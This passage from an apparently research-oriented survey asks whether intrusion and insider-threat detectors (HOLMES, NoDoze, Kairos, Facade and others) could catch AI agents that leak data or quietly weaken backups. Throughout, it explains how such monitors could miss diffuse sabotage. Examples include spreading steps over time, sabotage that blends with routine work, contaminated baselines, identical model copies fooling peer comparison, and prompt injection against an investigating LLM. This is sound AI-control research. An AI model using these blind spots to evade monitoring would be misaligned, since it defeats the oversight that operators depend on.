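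That requirement can lead to both missed sabotage and false alarms. If the agent works only with internal systems, the rules for initial compromise may never match, and then reading the customer table and sending out the archive would not count as suspicious either. If the agent reads even one web page from an address outside the trusted list, HOLMES counts the read as a low-severity initial compromise. This meets the requirement from then on, so the later rules can match the agent's ordinary work.

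In that situation HOLMES would raise an alarm over the leak if the customer table were on the list of sensitive files, the packing program counted as a command-line utility and the outside address were not trusted. The web page would have low severity (2) for initial compromise, the packing program medium (6) for foothold, the table medium (6) for reconnaissance and the outgoing archive high (8) for completing the mission. The score would be 2^1.1 × 6^1.2 × 6^1.4 × 8^1.6, or about 6,300, well above the threshold of 1,378. But a legitimate delivery of customer data to a contractor involves the same steps and would get the same score.

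If regular deliveries also occurred during training, the noise filter could suppress their alarms. It would then also suppress the alarm for a leak to a regular contractor's address, as long as the archive was no larger than usual. A leak to a new address would still raise an alarm, but so would the first delivery to every new contractor. An analyst would have to judge these cases by how unusual they were, which HOLMES's score does not measure.

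The path factor doesn't help separate the leak from the agent's other work. Every program the agent starts descends from its runtime, so the path factor is 1 for all of them and prunes nothing. It can still exclude other people's programs that happen to read the agent's files. With an intruder, the main task is to separate hostile activity from the legitimate activity around it, but an agent's hostile and legitimate activity come from the same process.

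The false alarms in the live experiment point to the same difficulty. HOLMES added up an administrator's actions in a remote session and reached a score high enough to count as an attack. Milajerdi and colleagues suggest that the software stop marking programs as untrusted when a service that checks logins starts them. This is sensible against intruders who have no valid login, but an untrusted agent has one, so the change could exempt it from monitoring whenever it connected through such a service.

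Repeating a step also doesn't raise the HOLMES score, because HOLMES counts only the highest severity in each stage. With all weights at 1, fifty low-severity steps in one stage score 2, the same as a single step, while one low-severity step in each of the seven stages scores 2^7 = 128. Even with HOLMES's actual weights, seven low-severity stages score only about 891, below the threshold. An agent that copied a customer database in fifty small reads would score no higher for reconnaissance than an agent that read one record.

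RapSheet avoids the first of these problems because a group can start with any alert and doesn't have to include a break-in. But its score depends heavily on the number of tactics, and an agent with legitimate access needs few of them. The leak might produce only two relevant alerts, one for collecting data and one for sending it out. If each alert scored 9, the leak would score 81, while four such alerts in the order of an ordinary intrusion would score 6,561.

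An innocent agent's score could rise indefinitely. Suppose its normal work triggers at least one alert for each of 10 tactics every day, and either its runtime keeps running or a notes file connects one day's work to the next. After ten days, RapSheet could find a complete sequence in the right order by taking the first tactic from the first day, the second from the second day, and so on. If each alert scores 9, multiplying the ten scores gives about 3.5 billion. Ranking agents by this score would mostly show which had worked longest and on the most varied tasks.

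HOLMES would find even less evidence in the backup case. Of its 16 rules, the one for destroying a system is the most likely to apply, and only if it covered backup archives. Deleting the old archive would then count as critical. Combined with a low-severity initial compromise and an ordinary command-line program, the deletion would score about 730, too low for an alarm. If the agent had also used a standard command to gain administrator rights, the score would be about 10,900, high enough for an alarm. The alarm would thus depend on a command that administrators use all the time, and the shorter retention period and redirected notices would not affect the outcome.

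### What rules for agents would need

Some of these problems have fairly simple remedies. Milajerdi and colleagues note that a company could choose other stages and weights, and their method does not require the first stage to be a break-in. For an agent, the first stage could be a departure from its task, such as reading records that the task did not call for. Later stages could include weakening oversight, weakening the company's ability to recover, and sending data out. Rules for detecting these stages would need information about the task, which a kernel log does not contain.

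Splitting the runtime's work by task, which removes false links in tracing, would also reduce false alarms here. If software joined alerts from two tasks only when data passed between them, a month of unrelated work would no longer look like an attack. The leak would stay connected, but the backup changes would probably fall into separate groups, making that case harder to detect.

The path factor could count decision-makers instead of processes. If an employee read the agent's summary and chose to forward it, the path would have a factor of 2, because the agent did not control the employee's decision. Copies of one model should probably count as a single decision-maker, since if one is disposed to sabotage, the others could be too. HOLMES has trouble with attacks through several entry points. Milajerdi and colleagues acknowledge that steps with no information flow between them form separate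 graphs, which might need further analysis to connect.

Repetition is harder to handle. Rules could add up the data an agent reads over many steps, or count the different records it touches, so that the fifty small reads stand out. But honest work also raises these totals. A fair score would have to compare them with what the task required or how much work the agent did, and a wrong estimate of either would bring back the false alarms.

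A security team could apply Cuppens and Miège's preconditions to the backup case by describing the harm itself as a final step. Its preconditions would be that no adequate recent backup exists, no older archive remains and nobody receives failure notices. Each of the agent's changes would satisfy one precondition, so the software could connect them through the outcome even though none of them led to another. The rule would work for changes made in any order and over any length of time, as long as the software tracked the current state of the backups. It would also catch honest mistakes that left the company just as exposed. But someone has to think of each harmful outcome in advance, and an agent with broad permissions could cause many that nobody had listed.

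## Scoring how unusual a chain of events is

HOLMES and RapSheet score a step mainly by its kind, so they give little weight to whether an agent is making its hundredth delivery to a contractor or its first to a stranger. *NODOZE* (Hassan, Guo and colleagues, 2019) takes this history into account by scoring a chain of events according to how often each event has happened before. Other systems train a model of normal activity and measure how much new activity differs from it.

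### Frequencies along a path

NoDoze ranks alerts from another detector so that analysts can start with the most suspicious. Hassan and colleagues give an example with two alerts from one office computer. A front-desk worker had downloaded ransomware, thinking it was a PDF reader, and it connected to other machines. When the computer became slow, a technician ran a diagnostic script on it, and the script also connected to another machine. The two connections look alike, but the events around them differ. The ransomware came from a website that hardly anyone in the company visited, and it led the print service to start a program that encrypted files, while the script ran commands that technicians use routinely.

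NoDoze therefore traces backward and forward from each alert and lists the paths that run through it, up to a maximum length. It describes each event on a path by its source, its destination and the relation between them, such as "agent sends to address". The event's transition probability M is the share of the source's past events of that kind that went to that destination:

M = count(source, relation, destination) / count(source, relation, any destination)

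NoDoze counts an event at most once per host per day. If an agent on one host sent data out on 50 days, and sent data to a particular contractor on 45 of those days, M for that contractor is 0.9. For an address the agent has never sent data to, M is 0.

NoDoze also gives every process, file and address an IN score and an OUT score between 0 and 1. A process's IN score is the share of days on which nothing new flowed into it, and its OUT score is the share on which nothing new flowed out. Files and addresses get their scores from simple rules. Executable files and known malicious addresses score low, for example, and most other files get 0.5. The regularity of a path is a product over its events, and its anomaly score is one minus that:

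regularity = product over all events of IN(source) × M × OUT(destination)

anomaly = 1 − regularity

These scores could cause trouble with agents. An agent that receives new material every day has an IN score of 0, so every path on which it is a source would get the maximum anomaly score of 1. The paper's explanation contradicts its formula, however, because it gives a process that constantly sends data a high OUT score. On that reading, a busy agent's scores would be close to 1 and would hardly matter. Setting IN and OUT to 1 shows the effect of the frequencies alone:

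| Transition probabilities | Regularity | Anomaly |
|---|---|---|
| 0.9, 0.8, 0.01 | 0.0072 | 0.993 |
| Three events at 0.9 | 0.729 | 0.271 |
| Ten events at 0.9 | 0.349 | 0.651 |

One rare event is enough to give a path a high score. But a path with ten events at 0.9 also scores more than twice as high as a path with three such events, even though its events are no rarer.

### Correcting for length

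To remove this effect, Hassan and colleagues measure how the average anomaly score of false alerts grows with path length. From this they derive a factor α and multiply the regularity by it once for each event. In a simplified example where events in false alerts typically have a probability of 0.9, setting α to 1/0.9, or about 1.11, gives typical harmless paths the same score at any length.

With this correction, the anomaly score of ten events at 0.9 falls from 0.651 to 0. Ten events at 0.8 still score 0.692 because each is rarer than a typical harmless event, while three score 0.298. The score of the path with the 0.01 event falls only from 0.993 to 0.990.

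A long chain of mildly unusual steps therefore stands out only if its steps are, on average, rarer than those in harmless alerts. If the steps in an agent's sabotage are as common as those in its ordinary maintenance, the correction for length cancels everything the chain's length added to the score. Leaving out the correction would be no better, because long harmless tasks would then rank as more unusual than short ones.

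The formula also multiplies the probabilities of single steps, and each probability depends only on that step's own source. It therefore doesn't score a new combination of familiar steps as unusual. This is a serious limitation for detecting diffuse sabotage, where the combination may be the only unusual thing.

New events cause the opposite problem. An event with no precedent has a probability of 0, which makes the whole product 0, so every path containing one gets the same maximum anomaly score of 1. NoDoze identifies a process by its program and command-line arguments, and agents write new commands all the time, so many of an agent's legitimate paths could get this score. Ignoring the arguments would reduce these false alarms, but NoDoze could then fail to distinguish a command that shortens the backup retention period from one that lengthens it.

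### The test at NEC Labs

Hassan and colleagues tested NoDoze on 191 computers in daily use at NEC Labs America. They built the frequency table from 10 days of activity. Over five days they staged 50 attacks, 10 based on real intrusions and 40 using recent malware. A commercial detector raised 364 alerts, 50 true and 314 false. With a threshold that kept all 50 true alerts, NoDoze removed 84% of the false alarms. About 50 false alarms remained, so the share of true alerts rose from 14% to about half. The researchers estimate that this would save analysts about 90 hours.

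The threshold was chosen using the same alerts used to test it, so it might perform worse on a new set. Fifty attacks in five days is also far more than most companies would face. With one attack and the same number of false alarms, only about one in 51 of the remaining alerts would be true.

One of the staged attacks resembles the leak case. An employee of an app company collected unreleased designs, packed them into an archive, moved it to another computer and uploaded it to an outside server. The employee's script also set off decoy alerts to keep the analysts busy. NoDoze ranked the real alert first because nobody in the organization had ever copied an archive into the file server's directory and then sent it out. It also reduced the graph that analysts had to examine from 5,364 nodes to 23. But the agent in the leak case packs and sends archives as part of its job, so the same kind of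 chain might contain nothing rare.

### Comparing whole histories

*UNICORN* (Han, Pasquier and colleagues, 2020) compares a machine's whole history with histories recorded during normal operation. Its input is a provenance graph that grows one edge at a time. For each node, UNICORN computes a label that summarizes, in time order, what flowed into it over the last few steps, usually three. It then counts how many nodes have each label. The resulting histogram shows how common each small pattern is, such as a file written by a process that had just read from the network.

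New labels keep appearing, so UNICORN compresses the histogram into a sketch, a list of fixed length. Comparing two sketches gives an estimate of how similar their histograms are. To calculate the similarity exactly, take the smaller and larger share for each pattern, then divide the sum of the smaller shares by the sum of the larger ones. If three patterns have shares of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2 in one histogram and 0.5, 0.2 and 0.3 in another, the similarity is 0.9 / 1.1, or about 0.82. Older patterns gradually lose weight unless they are causally connected to recent activity, so the sketch can follow changes while retaining the start of a slow attack.

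During training, UNICORN takes a series of sketches from each normal run. It groups similar sketches into clusters, which correspond to phases such as start-up and steady operation, and records the order in which the phases occur. After training, UNICORN raises an alarm if a new sketch fits neither the current phase nor one that may come next, so the cluster sizes and the recorded order serve as the threshold.

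Sabotage that changes only a few patterns among thousands would barely affect such a sketch, and the leak might not produce a new pattern at all. Yang, Xu and colleagues (2023) note in *ProGraPher* that UNICORN considers only the types of nodes and edges. The three steps back from the outside address lead to the agent, the archive and the packing program. UNICORN would record these as a process, a file and another process, which is the same pattern an ordinary delivery produces. The customer table is further back, and UNICORN would treat it as just another file anyway.

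Han and colleagues found that attacks were harder to detect when the attacker already knew the system. UNICORN performed almost perfectly on the DARPA data, but on the harder of two attacks the researchers staged themselves, its recall was 80% and its precision 75%. They attribute part of the difference to DARPA's attackers leaving traces while they looked for weaknesses. In the staged attacks, the attacker could strike "without any prior unusual behavior". An agent that has worked on a system for months would have the same advantage.

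### Measuring surprise

*KAIROS* (Cheng, Lv and colleagues, 2024) scores individual edges with a neural network. It distinguishes nine types of interaction, including reading a file, starting a process and sending data. For every node, it keeps a list of numbers that summarizes what has happened to that node so far. When a new edge appears, the network estimates the probability of each of the nine types from the two nodes, their histories and their neighbors. Its input does not include the edge's actual type.

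The error is the negative logarithm of the probability the network gave to the actual type. If the network gave a read a probability of 0.95 and a read occurred, the error is about 0.05. If it gave sending data a probability of 0.02 and the process sent data, the error is about 3.9. Training uses only normal activity and adjusts the network to make these errors small. Large errors later suggest that a process is doing something it did not do in similar circumstances during training.

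Kairos divides time into windows of 15 minutes. An edge is suspicious if its error is more than 1.5 standard deviations above the average for its window. A node is suspicious if it belongs to such an edge and is also rare, which Kairos measures as follows:

rarity = ln(N / (N_v + 1))

N is the number of windows in the normal data and N_v is the number that contain the node. With 1,000 windows, a node that has never appeared before has a rarity of 6.9, and a node that appears in 999 of them has a rarity of 0.

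Windows that share a suspicious node join the same queue, however far apart they are. Each window's score is the average error of its suspicious edges, and the queue's score is the product of its windows' scores. Windows scoring 2, 3 and 4 would give the queue a score of 24. Cheng and colleagues set the alarm threshold using a separate set of normal data, so they need no examples of attacks.

An agent's runtime would normally be too common to connect windows in this way. This avoids joining all of the agent's work into one enormous queue, but connecting the steps of the leak then depends on the summary file. The file is new and therefore rare, so it could connect Monday to Friday, but only if it belonged to a surprising edge on both days. Monday's edge would probably not be surprising, because writing the summary was the agent's job.

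Kairos can also miss unusual events whose type is easy to predict. When a process and a file interact, Kairos may correctly predict a read even if the process has never opened that file before. In one DARPA attack, Kairos left out a compromised browser's connections to two malicious addresses, because browsers often communicate with outside addresses. It still detected the attack from what the browser did next. An agent that leaks data to an outside address may not do anything else unusual, so Kairos could miss the leak.

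### Other detectors and language models

Other systems use different units of analysis. ThreaTrace trains a separate model for each type of node and flags individual nodes that do not fit. Orthrus traces the dependencies around suspicious activity to reconstruct attack paths. Velox also flags nodes but does not link them into a sequence.

An analyst still has to explain these outputs, and some recent systems give part of that work to a language model. *Know the Normal, Track the Attack* (Zheng, He and colleagues, 2026) describes one such system, ANCHOR. Its first stage resembles Kairos but sets a separate threshold for each type of interaction, because some types are harder to predict even in normal use. A language model then examines each process in the suspicious windows and everything that process interacted with. The model also receives descriptions of normal behavior on that system,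 rules about risky file access and a case file of earlier findings.

The descriptions of normal behavior address a weakness that Zheng and colleagues found in an earlier system, OCR-APT, whose language model had described routine monitoring commands as reconnaissance by an attacker. When both systems used the same language model, ANCHOR recovered 14 of 16 known signs of one attack and OCR-APT recovered 7, but ANCHOR assigned only 6 of those 14 to the right attack stage.

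The case file lets ANCHOR interpret Friday's events in light of Monday's, but it includes only findings that ANCHOR rates as highly suspicious. This prevents early mistakes from influencing later judgments, but it also prevents weak evidence from accumulating. If the model rated Monday's read as probably harmless, the case file would not include it on Friday. A file for weaker suspicions would fill up with honest work, so the designers would need a way to decide which suspicions to keep.

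Zheng and colleagues assume that nobody manipulates the investigating language model. That assumption is less safe when the suspect is an AI agent, because the agent chooses the file names and commands the model will read and could put a prompt injection in them. The investigating model might also be another copy of the suspect.

### When sabotage includes something rare

All these systems assume that some part of an attack looks different from normal activity. Hassan and colleagues state this assumption most clearly. They require at least one anomalous event before or after a true alert, and they exclude attacks made up entirely of events that are normal in the company. They also assume that the underlying detector has already raised an alert. An intruder will usually do something new, if only by breaking in, but an agent that already has access may not need to.

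In the leak case, the answer depends largely on the address, as it did with HOLMES's noise filter. A new address would give the path an anomaly score of 1. If the archive goes to a regular contractor who should not have the customer data, every event may be familiar. Only the contents of the archive would then be unusual, and these systems do not examine them. A record of who sent what kind of data to whom might reveal the leak.

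The level of detail in the log also matters. If the software treats every new file name as a new event, the leak contains several rare events, but so does almost everything else the agent does. Grouping similar files makes honest work look more familiar, but it may do the same for the leak. A useful grouping would separate customer records from price lists while ignoring differences such as the date in a file name.

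The backup case might meet the condition more easily. Companies seldom change how long they keep backups, so edits to that setting could be rare. If the agent wrote to configuration files on 200 days and to this one on 2 of those days, the transition probability would be 0.01, which would give the path a score of at least 0.99 before any length correction. But an honest change would get the same score, and so would an edit that lengthened the retention period, because NoDoze records that the agent wrote to the file but not what it wrote.

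Redirecting the failure notices might be rare for the same reason. Both systems could miss the deletion of the old archive, because neither NoDoze nor Kairos has a category for deleting a file. They could record that the agent started a deletion program, if it used one. Even if an analyst saw all three changes, NoDoze would give them no extra weight for occurring together unless they lay on the same path. The condition is therefore necessary for these systems to find sabotage, but it is not enough to tell sabotage from unusual maintenance.

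### When the work changes

When normal work changes, a detector trained on the old pattern will raise false alarms. Kairos did this on an Android device when a program called screencap, which had not appeared in training, started running. Cheng and colleagues retrained the network on the time windows from the first day's false alarms. On the second day, Kairos raised two fewer false alarms and still found all six windows that contained an attack.

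Agents are likely to need such updates often, because a new assignment or software tool can change what an agent does, and a new model can change how it does every task. Han and colleagues found that UNICORN worked best on machines with uniform, well-defined tasks, and they expect it to have more difficulty with workstations, where activity is more varied. An agent that both writes reports and repairs servers is more like a workstation in this respect.

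Varied behavior can also make a detector too tolerant. *ProvAgent* (Yan, An et al., 2026) describes a system that learns how each program normally behaves and draws a boundary around that behavior, wide enough to include a chosen share of the normal examples. The boundary for a web server can be narrow, because web servers do much the same thing every day. An agent's runtime always has the same name but may act like a report writer, a programmer or an administrator, so its boundary would have to be wide, and some sabotage would probably fall inside it. Giving each kind of task its own boundary would help, as long as the agent cannot choose which boundary the detector applies.

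### Baselines that already contain sabotage

Retraining is also risky because the new data may include an unnoticed attack. UNICORN keeps its model fixed after training so that an intruder can't gradually train it to classify hostile activity as normal. A fixed model raises more false alarms as normal work changes, and administrators must eventually retrain it on data they know to be clean.

Security teams investigating an intruder can look for clean data from before the break-in. Data from before an AI agent arrived contains none of the agent's behavior, so a model trained on it would treat much of the agent's honest work as abnormal. A model trained on the agent's later activity would learn to treat any sabotage in that activity as normal. The method from Yan and colleagues needs only a short harmless period to start with, but even a short period is hard to certify as harmless if each harmful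 step looks like ordinary work.

Contamination can make NoDoze's formula score a repeated leak as less anomalous than an honest delivery. Suppose an agent sends data out on 50 days, and on 10 of them it leaks records to the same address. The probability for that address is 0.2. If the other two events on the path each have a probability of 0.9, the anomaly score is 1 − 0.9 × 0.9 × 0.2, or 0.838, before any length correction. If an honest contractor received deliveries on only 2 of the 50 days, the probability for the contractor's address would be 0.04, and a path with the same other events would score 0.968.

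Counting each event once per host per day offers some protection, since a thousand leaks from one host in an afternoon add at most one to the count. It protects less against sabotage that continues for weeks or that many copies of the agent carry out on different hosts. A hundred copies, each on its own host, could add a hundred to the count in a day.

The effect of contamination is harder to predict for learned models. Cheng and colleagues used Kairos to repeat an experiment, first done with the detector ShadeWatcher, in which the training data include one day of an attack and the detector then looks for the attack on the next day. Kairos lost almost no accuracy, but they call this kind of test misleading because the attackers did different things on the two days. A model would be much more likely to learn a leak as normal if an agent leaked data the same way every Friday.

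Analysts can also contaminate a baseline by mistake. ANCHOR lets them add false alarms to its descriptions of normal behavior so that it stops reporting similar activity. If an analyst accepted the shortened retention period in the backup case as a way to save money, the next such change would look normal. This risk is greater with diffuse sabotage, because even a careful analyst may have good reason to accept each step. A dated record of additions to the baseline would at least let the company remove those entries and recheck old activity if it later discovered the harm.

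An agent that behaves honestly while it expects close supervision provides uncontaminated training data, even if it intends to cause harm later. Its sabotage could then look unusual compared with its earlier work, if the harmful steps differ from the honest ones in something the log records.

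## Comparing an agent with its own past and with its peers

Intrusion detection mostly looks for things that no legitimate user should do, such as exploiting a software flaw. Insiders have permission for most of what they do, and *Automated Insider Threat Detection System Using User and Role-Based Profile Assessment* (Legg, Buckley and colleagues, 2017) argues that traditional intrusion detection cannot identify them. Security teams instead look for changes in behavior by comparing each person with their own past and with people in similar jobs. NIDES, an early monitoring system from the research institute SRI, learned what was normal for both individual users and groups.

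In a survey by the security vendor Trellix, 78% of 600 security chiefs counted AI agents and machine identities as insider risk (Pogorelec, 2026, *Most companies count AI agents as insiders*).

### From a day's activity to a risk score

*Detecting Insider Threats in a Real Corporate Database of Computer Usage Activity* (Senator, Goldberg and colleagues, 2013) describes PRODIGAL, a research system built for DARPA's Anomaly Detection at Multiple Scales (ADAMS) program. PRODIGAL first reduces each user-day, meaning everything one person did in a day, to a row of more than 100 numbers called features. The features include the number of print jobs and the share of file activity that involved removable drives.

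The next step is to compare each feature with a personal baseline. PRODIGAL can express a day's value as a percentile of the same user's other days. If an agent reads 900 customer records on Friday and read fewer on 97 of its last 100 working days, Friday is at the 97th percentile.

A personal baseline doesn't reveal whether a user's normal behavior is itself unusual, so the software also needs a peer group. *Detecting Security Threats from Logon Data* (2026) suggests this formula:

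peer score = (m − median of peers) / (1.4826 × MAD + ε)

Here m is the user's value, and MAD is the median distance of the peers from their median. The factor 1.4826 makes the MAD comparable to a standard deviation, and ε is a tiny number that prevents division by zero. If five other agents with the same job read 300, 350, 400, 450 and 500 records, their median is 400 and the MAD is 50. The agent that read 900 gets a score of 500 / 74.1, or about 6.7.

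An agent that reads 900 records every day would get the same peer score, but that number would be normal for its personal baseline. If all six agents read 900 records one Friday to prepare a quarterly report, their personal scores would be high and their peer scores would be 0.

Analysts need a single ranking, so the last step combines the scores. Young, Memory and colleagues, in *Detecting Unknown Insider Threat Scenarios*, did this in PRODIGAL with an existing method that needs no examples of attacks. It marks the user-days that individual detectors rank highest, about 1% of the total, and starts with the detector whose scores agree best with these marks. To combine detectors that make different mistakes, it then tries averaging in the others' scores, beginning with those least like the current average. It keeps a detector only if the new average agrees with the marks at least as well as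 the old one.

### Spotting a stranger in someone's account

An early test of personal baselines concerned masqueraders, people who use someone else's account. Schonlau, DuMouchel and colleagues (2001), in *Computer Intrusion*, recorded 15,000 commands from each of about 70 Unix users. They chose 50 users as targets and took each target's first 5,000 commands as a baseline. They inserted blocks of 100 commands from the remaining users into the targets' later commands. The researchers who analyzed the data did not know where these blocks were.

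The six methods compared missed between 31% and 66% of the masqueraders' blocks and flagged between 1.4% and 6.7% of the harmless ones. Four of the methods were set to flag only 1% of harmless blocks, but all four flagged more. At a false-positive rate of 1%, even the best methods missed about 70% of the masqueraders' blocks.

The test was deliberately hard. The masqueraders were ordinary users doing ordinary work, and for privacy reasons the logs recorded only command names, not the files the commands acted on. In one respect, though, an insider is harder to find than a masquerader, because the account's activity still reflects its owner's usual habits rather than another person's.

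One masquerader repeatedly ran three commands that the account's owner also ran, but in an order the owner had never used. Methods that tracked which command followed which raised their scores, while a method that looked for rare commands lowered its score. Modeling the order of events can therefore reveal some of the new combinations of familiar steps that NoDoze overlooks. However, these methods compared consecutive commands, and the steps of the leak are days apart.

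### Simulated employees and real ones

Companies rarely share logs of their employees' behavior, so many researchers use the CERT Insider Threat Dataset, which is synthetic. In *Bridging the Gap*, Glasser and Lindauer explain how they generated such data for the ADAMS program. Their software simulates employees with friends, interests and a level of job satisfaction, and adds attacks based on scenarios developed with counterintelligence experts. According to *Insight-LLM* (2025), one version of the CERT dataset covers 1,000 employees and 32.8 million activities over 18 months. Only 7,316 of these activities are abnormal, and 70 employees carried them out.

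Glasser and Lindauer acknowledge that a researcher can use such data to check that a detector finds the people who use removable drives most often, but not to learn whether those people are more likely to be malicious. The designers decided how malicious employees behave, so finding those employees shows only that a detector can recognize the designers' idea of an insider.

The CERT data also seem too easy. *Chimera* (2025) presents a newer dataset in which language-model agents play the employees. According to the project's page, *Dataset and Source Code*, existing detectors averaged an F1 of 0.99 on CERT but 0.83 on the new data.

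Some methods also rely on attacks being concentrated in time. *Signal Decomposition Reveals Structure in Insider Threat Detection under Sparse Temporal Data* (2026), for example, builds on the observation that insiders' harmful behavior often falls within a few highly anomalous periods. Diffuse sabotage might have no such periods.

The ADAMS researchers later had real logs from about 5,500 employees of an unnamed company, each with about 1,000 recorded actions a day. Experts at CERT, a security research center, added simulated attacks to the records of real users without telling the PRODIGAL team what they were. Senator and colleagues ran 484 experiments on two months of this data. Of the ways they prepared the features, using percentiles of each user's own days worked best.

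In October 2012, the best detector using these percentiles had an area under the curve (AUC) of 0.979, meaning that a random user-day with an attack had a 97.9% chance of ranking above a random one without. But AUC measures the whole ranking, and analysts have time to read only the top of it. Only 2 of the 44 attack days were among this detector's top 50 user-days, and 5 were among its top 500. Another detector had an AUC of just 0.789 but placed 6 attack days in the top 50 and 12 in the top 500. The researchers had designed it to find a ringleader who recruits colleagues to steal company secrets, which was close to the attack that the experts had inserted.

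Young and colleagues extended the work to eight months and 27 attacks. Their combined ranking had an AUC between 0.72 and 0.90, always more than 90% of the best single detector's AUC. The best detector changed from month to month, and nobody could have known in advance which one to use. *Insider Threat Detection in PRODIGAL* (Goldberg, Young and colleagues, 2017) reports similar results over 16 months.

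In one scenario, two groups of three employees stole files to start rival companies. The theft made up only about 0.5% of these employees' activity that month. Even so, the best detector ranked a user-day from one group 17th and a user-day from the other 13th out of about 150,000, because file activity surged over five consecutive days. If the groups had copied the same files over six months, there might have been no surge to detect. The test could not cover such cases because the experts limited every attack to one month. Young and colleagues also warn that insiders who turn malicious gradually can make their new behavior part of their baseline.

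### Google's test on its own staff

*Facade* (Kantchelian, Neo and colleagues, 2024) describes a system that Google has used since 2018 to look for insider threats among more than 100,000 employees. Kantchelian and colleagues presented the work at the USENIX Security Symposium in August 2026.

When someone opens a document, database table or internal website, Facade compares two descriptions. One covers the person's job and the colleagues who share their meetings, code reviews or manager. The other lists who has used the resource before. Neural networks turn each description into a point in a shared space, and the distance between the points is the anomaly score. During training, Facade treats real accesses as normal and creates artificial anomalies by pairing one person's description with a resource that someone else used.

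Kantchelian and colleagues prove that, under certain conditions, the best possible model trained this way ranks accesses by a quantity called lift:

lift = P(action | context) / P(action)

Suppose 1% of all accesses are to payroll tables. If 20% of payroll staff's accesses are to these tables, their lift is 20% / 1% = 20. If only 0.01% of engineers' accesses are, their lift is 0.01, and Facade would give an engineer's access a high anomaly score. Facade would therefore treat a rare action as suspicious only if it is also rare for someone in that position, whereas NoDoze's frequencies would make any rare event look suspicious.

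To score a person, Facade groups similar accesses from the past seven days, takes the highest score in each group and adds these together. Fifty similar reads therefore count about as much as one, while three different odd actions count separately. This could work for the backup case, because the three changes would each add to the score even with no data flowing between them. But each change would still have to be unusual for the agent. Facade also records only which resource someone used, not what they did with it.

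Fifteen Google employees tested the system by spending two weeks looking for sensitive information outside their normal work, using their own accounts and choosing their own targets. When analysts could investigate only the ten highest-ranked people each day, their investigations covered 3 or 4 of the 15 attackers. The researchers assumed that analysts would recognize any attacker they investigated. Most of the attackers escaped, but ten people a day is less than 0.01% of the staff, while the earlier detectors that Kantchelian and colleagues reviewed often flagged more than 1%.

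The volunteers had to leave their usual area of work, which produced unusual activity for Facade to detect. Kantchelian and colleagues say it cannot detect malicious actions that look like everyday ones, such as reading sensitive files that a person's job requires. Google relies on other defenses for those. Facade can't monitor agents in its current form, because they don't have meetings or managers from which to build a description. Even if it could, it would probably miss the agent in the leak case reading the customer table, because that is part of the agent's job.

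### When the peers are copies

Other features could describe an agent. *Dynamic Reasoning in Next-Gen Detection and Response* (2026) lists several for accounts that don't belong to people, including a new destination for outgoing data, a first read of a dataset and a first connection to another service. An operator can also log the full text of every tool call, which gives a detector far more information than the command names in the masquerade test.

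Copies of an agent seem ideal for peer comparison. A company may have only two or three people in a specialized job, but hundreds of copies of one model doing the same work. Schonlau and colleagues note that unusual behavior is generally easier to spot in a homogeneous group, and copies of one model are about as alike as peers can be. If a prompt injection reaches one copy, or an intruder takes over its account, that copy should start to behave differently from the rest.

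But if the model itself is disposed to sabotage, its copies may all behave the same way. In the earlier example, suppose four of the six agents now read 900 records for a harmful purpose and the other two read 300 and 350 for honest work. For each of the four, the median of its peers is 900, so its score is 0. The median for each honest agent's peers is also 900, and four of those five peers read exactly 900, so the MAD is 0 and dividing by the tiny ε produces an enormous negative score. An analyst who investigated scores far from zero in either direction would investigate only the honest agents.

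Facade has a filter that would make this problem worse. When enough people with similar colleagues use similar resources at about the same time, Facade removes those events from its results, on the assumption that they have a common business reason. For requests to internal websites and services, this cut the false-positive rate by a factor of more than 20 at the strictest settings. Kantchelian and colleagues justify the filter by assuming that compromising several people is much harder than compromising one. But a single training process could give every copy of a model the same harmful disposition, and the filter would then hide the sabotage because it was widespread.

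Copies of an agent could also quickly contaminate Facade's training data, just as they could contaminate NoDoze's counts. When Kantchelian and colleagues added the attack events to Facade's training data as if they were normal, Facade could still find attacks after up to 16 repetitions, though it needed more audits. With 256 repetitions, it did worse than chance. Sixteen employees are unlikely to carry out the same theft by coincidence, but a company could easily run 256 copies of an agent in an afternoon, and those copies could all attempt the same attack.

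Comparing copies is therefore better at finding a fault in one copy than at finding a disposition they all share. It could still reveal a shared disposition if the copies acted on it only occasionally or in different ways. For example, if every copy had a 1% chance of redirecting failure notices, the few that did so would stand out.

A better peer group might include models from other developers, or people doing the same job. Replays would make comparing models practical, because an operator can give several models the same task on a copy of the system. Suppose an operator replays the instruction to reduce storage costs 100 times with each of two models. Both often shorten the retention period, but one also redirects failure notices in 60 runs and the other in only 1. The operator would then have reason to examine the first model more closely, though it might have been trained to keep inboxes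 tidy. Models from different developers may also share habits if they learned from similar data. As with AISI's replays, a model may behave differently if it detects signs of a simulation.

### New tasks and new models

An agent's work can change with every prompt, so separate baselines for different kinds of task would help, as they would with ProvAgent. Facade handles job changes by describing employees by their current position, and a similar system could describe agents by their current task. It would compare a database repair with other database repairs, including those by other agents, though an unusual task would have few others to compare it with.

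A model update is harder to handle. To a detector, it resembles a masquerade, in which a different user takes over a familiar account. The operator knows when the update happened but not which changes in behavior are harmless. The operator could replay old tasks with the new model to build a baseline before it starts work, but the baseline would cover only the kinds of task the operator had saved.

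A rolling baseline, which keeps adding recent activity, adapts to such changes automatically, but it also adapts to harmful ones. In an experiment in *From Admission to Invariants* (2026), an agent's choice of tools drifted slowly. The anomaly score from a rolling baseline peaked at 0.388 and then fell to 0.270 as the baseline adapted. The same detector could not detect that chains of delegation between agents were growing longer, because it counted only which tools the agents used.

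Leaving suspicious activity out of baseline updates doesn't fully solve the problem. When Schonlau and colleagues did this, the average score in the training data tended to fall. Alarm thresholds fell with it, until normal variation began to look like a masquerade. Two of their methods worked better without updates.

Human insiders also show signs that have no clear counterpart in agents. One PRODIGAL detector looks for saboteurs by combining unusual file access with open hostility toward the company or a sharp drop in contact with colleagues. Another looks for signs of stress, such as logging in early and leaving late on the same day. In Glasser and Lindauer's simulation, unhappy employees become less punctual. Agents work at any hour without strain, and their contacts depend on the task. An agent might express hostility in its written reasoning, but an agent that expresses none could be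 just as dangerous.

One constraint on human insiders probably does apply to agents. Young and colleagues point out that insiders must keep doing their legitimate work, since neglecting it would expose them. An agent that stopped completing its tasks would also attract attention. But this means that any sabotage is mixed with much useful work, which makes it harder to find.

Experts interviewed for *Signals in the Noise* (2026), a study of how to detect a loss of control over AI, still thought that comparison with a baseline was the most practical approach. One warned that a sufficiently advanced AI could blend into normal activity. The interviews also suggested that hand-written descriptions of known threats have historically worked better in cybersecurity than automated anomaly detection. This is consistent with the PRODIGAL results, where the detector designed for a particular kind of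 theft did best among the highest-ranked results.

### What Microsoft's tools record

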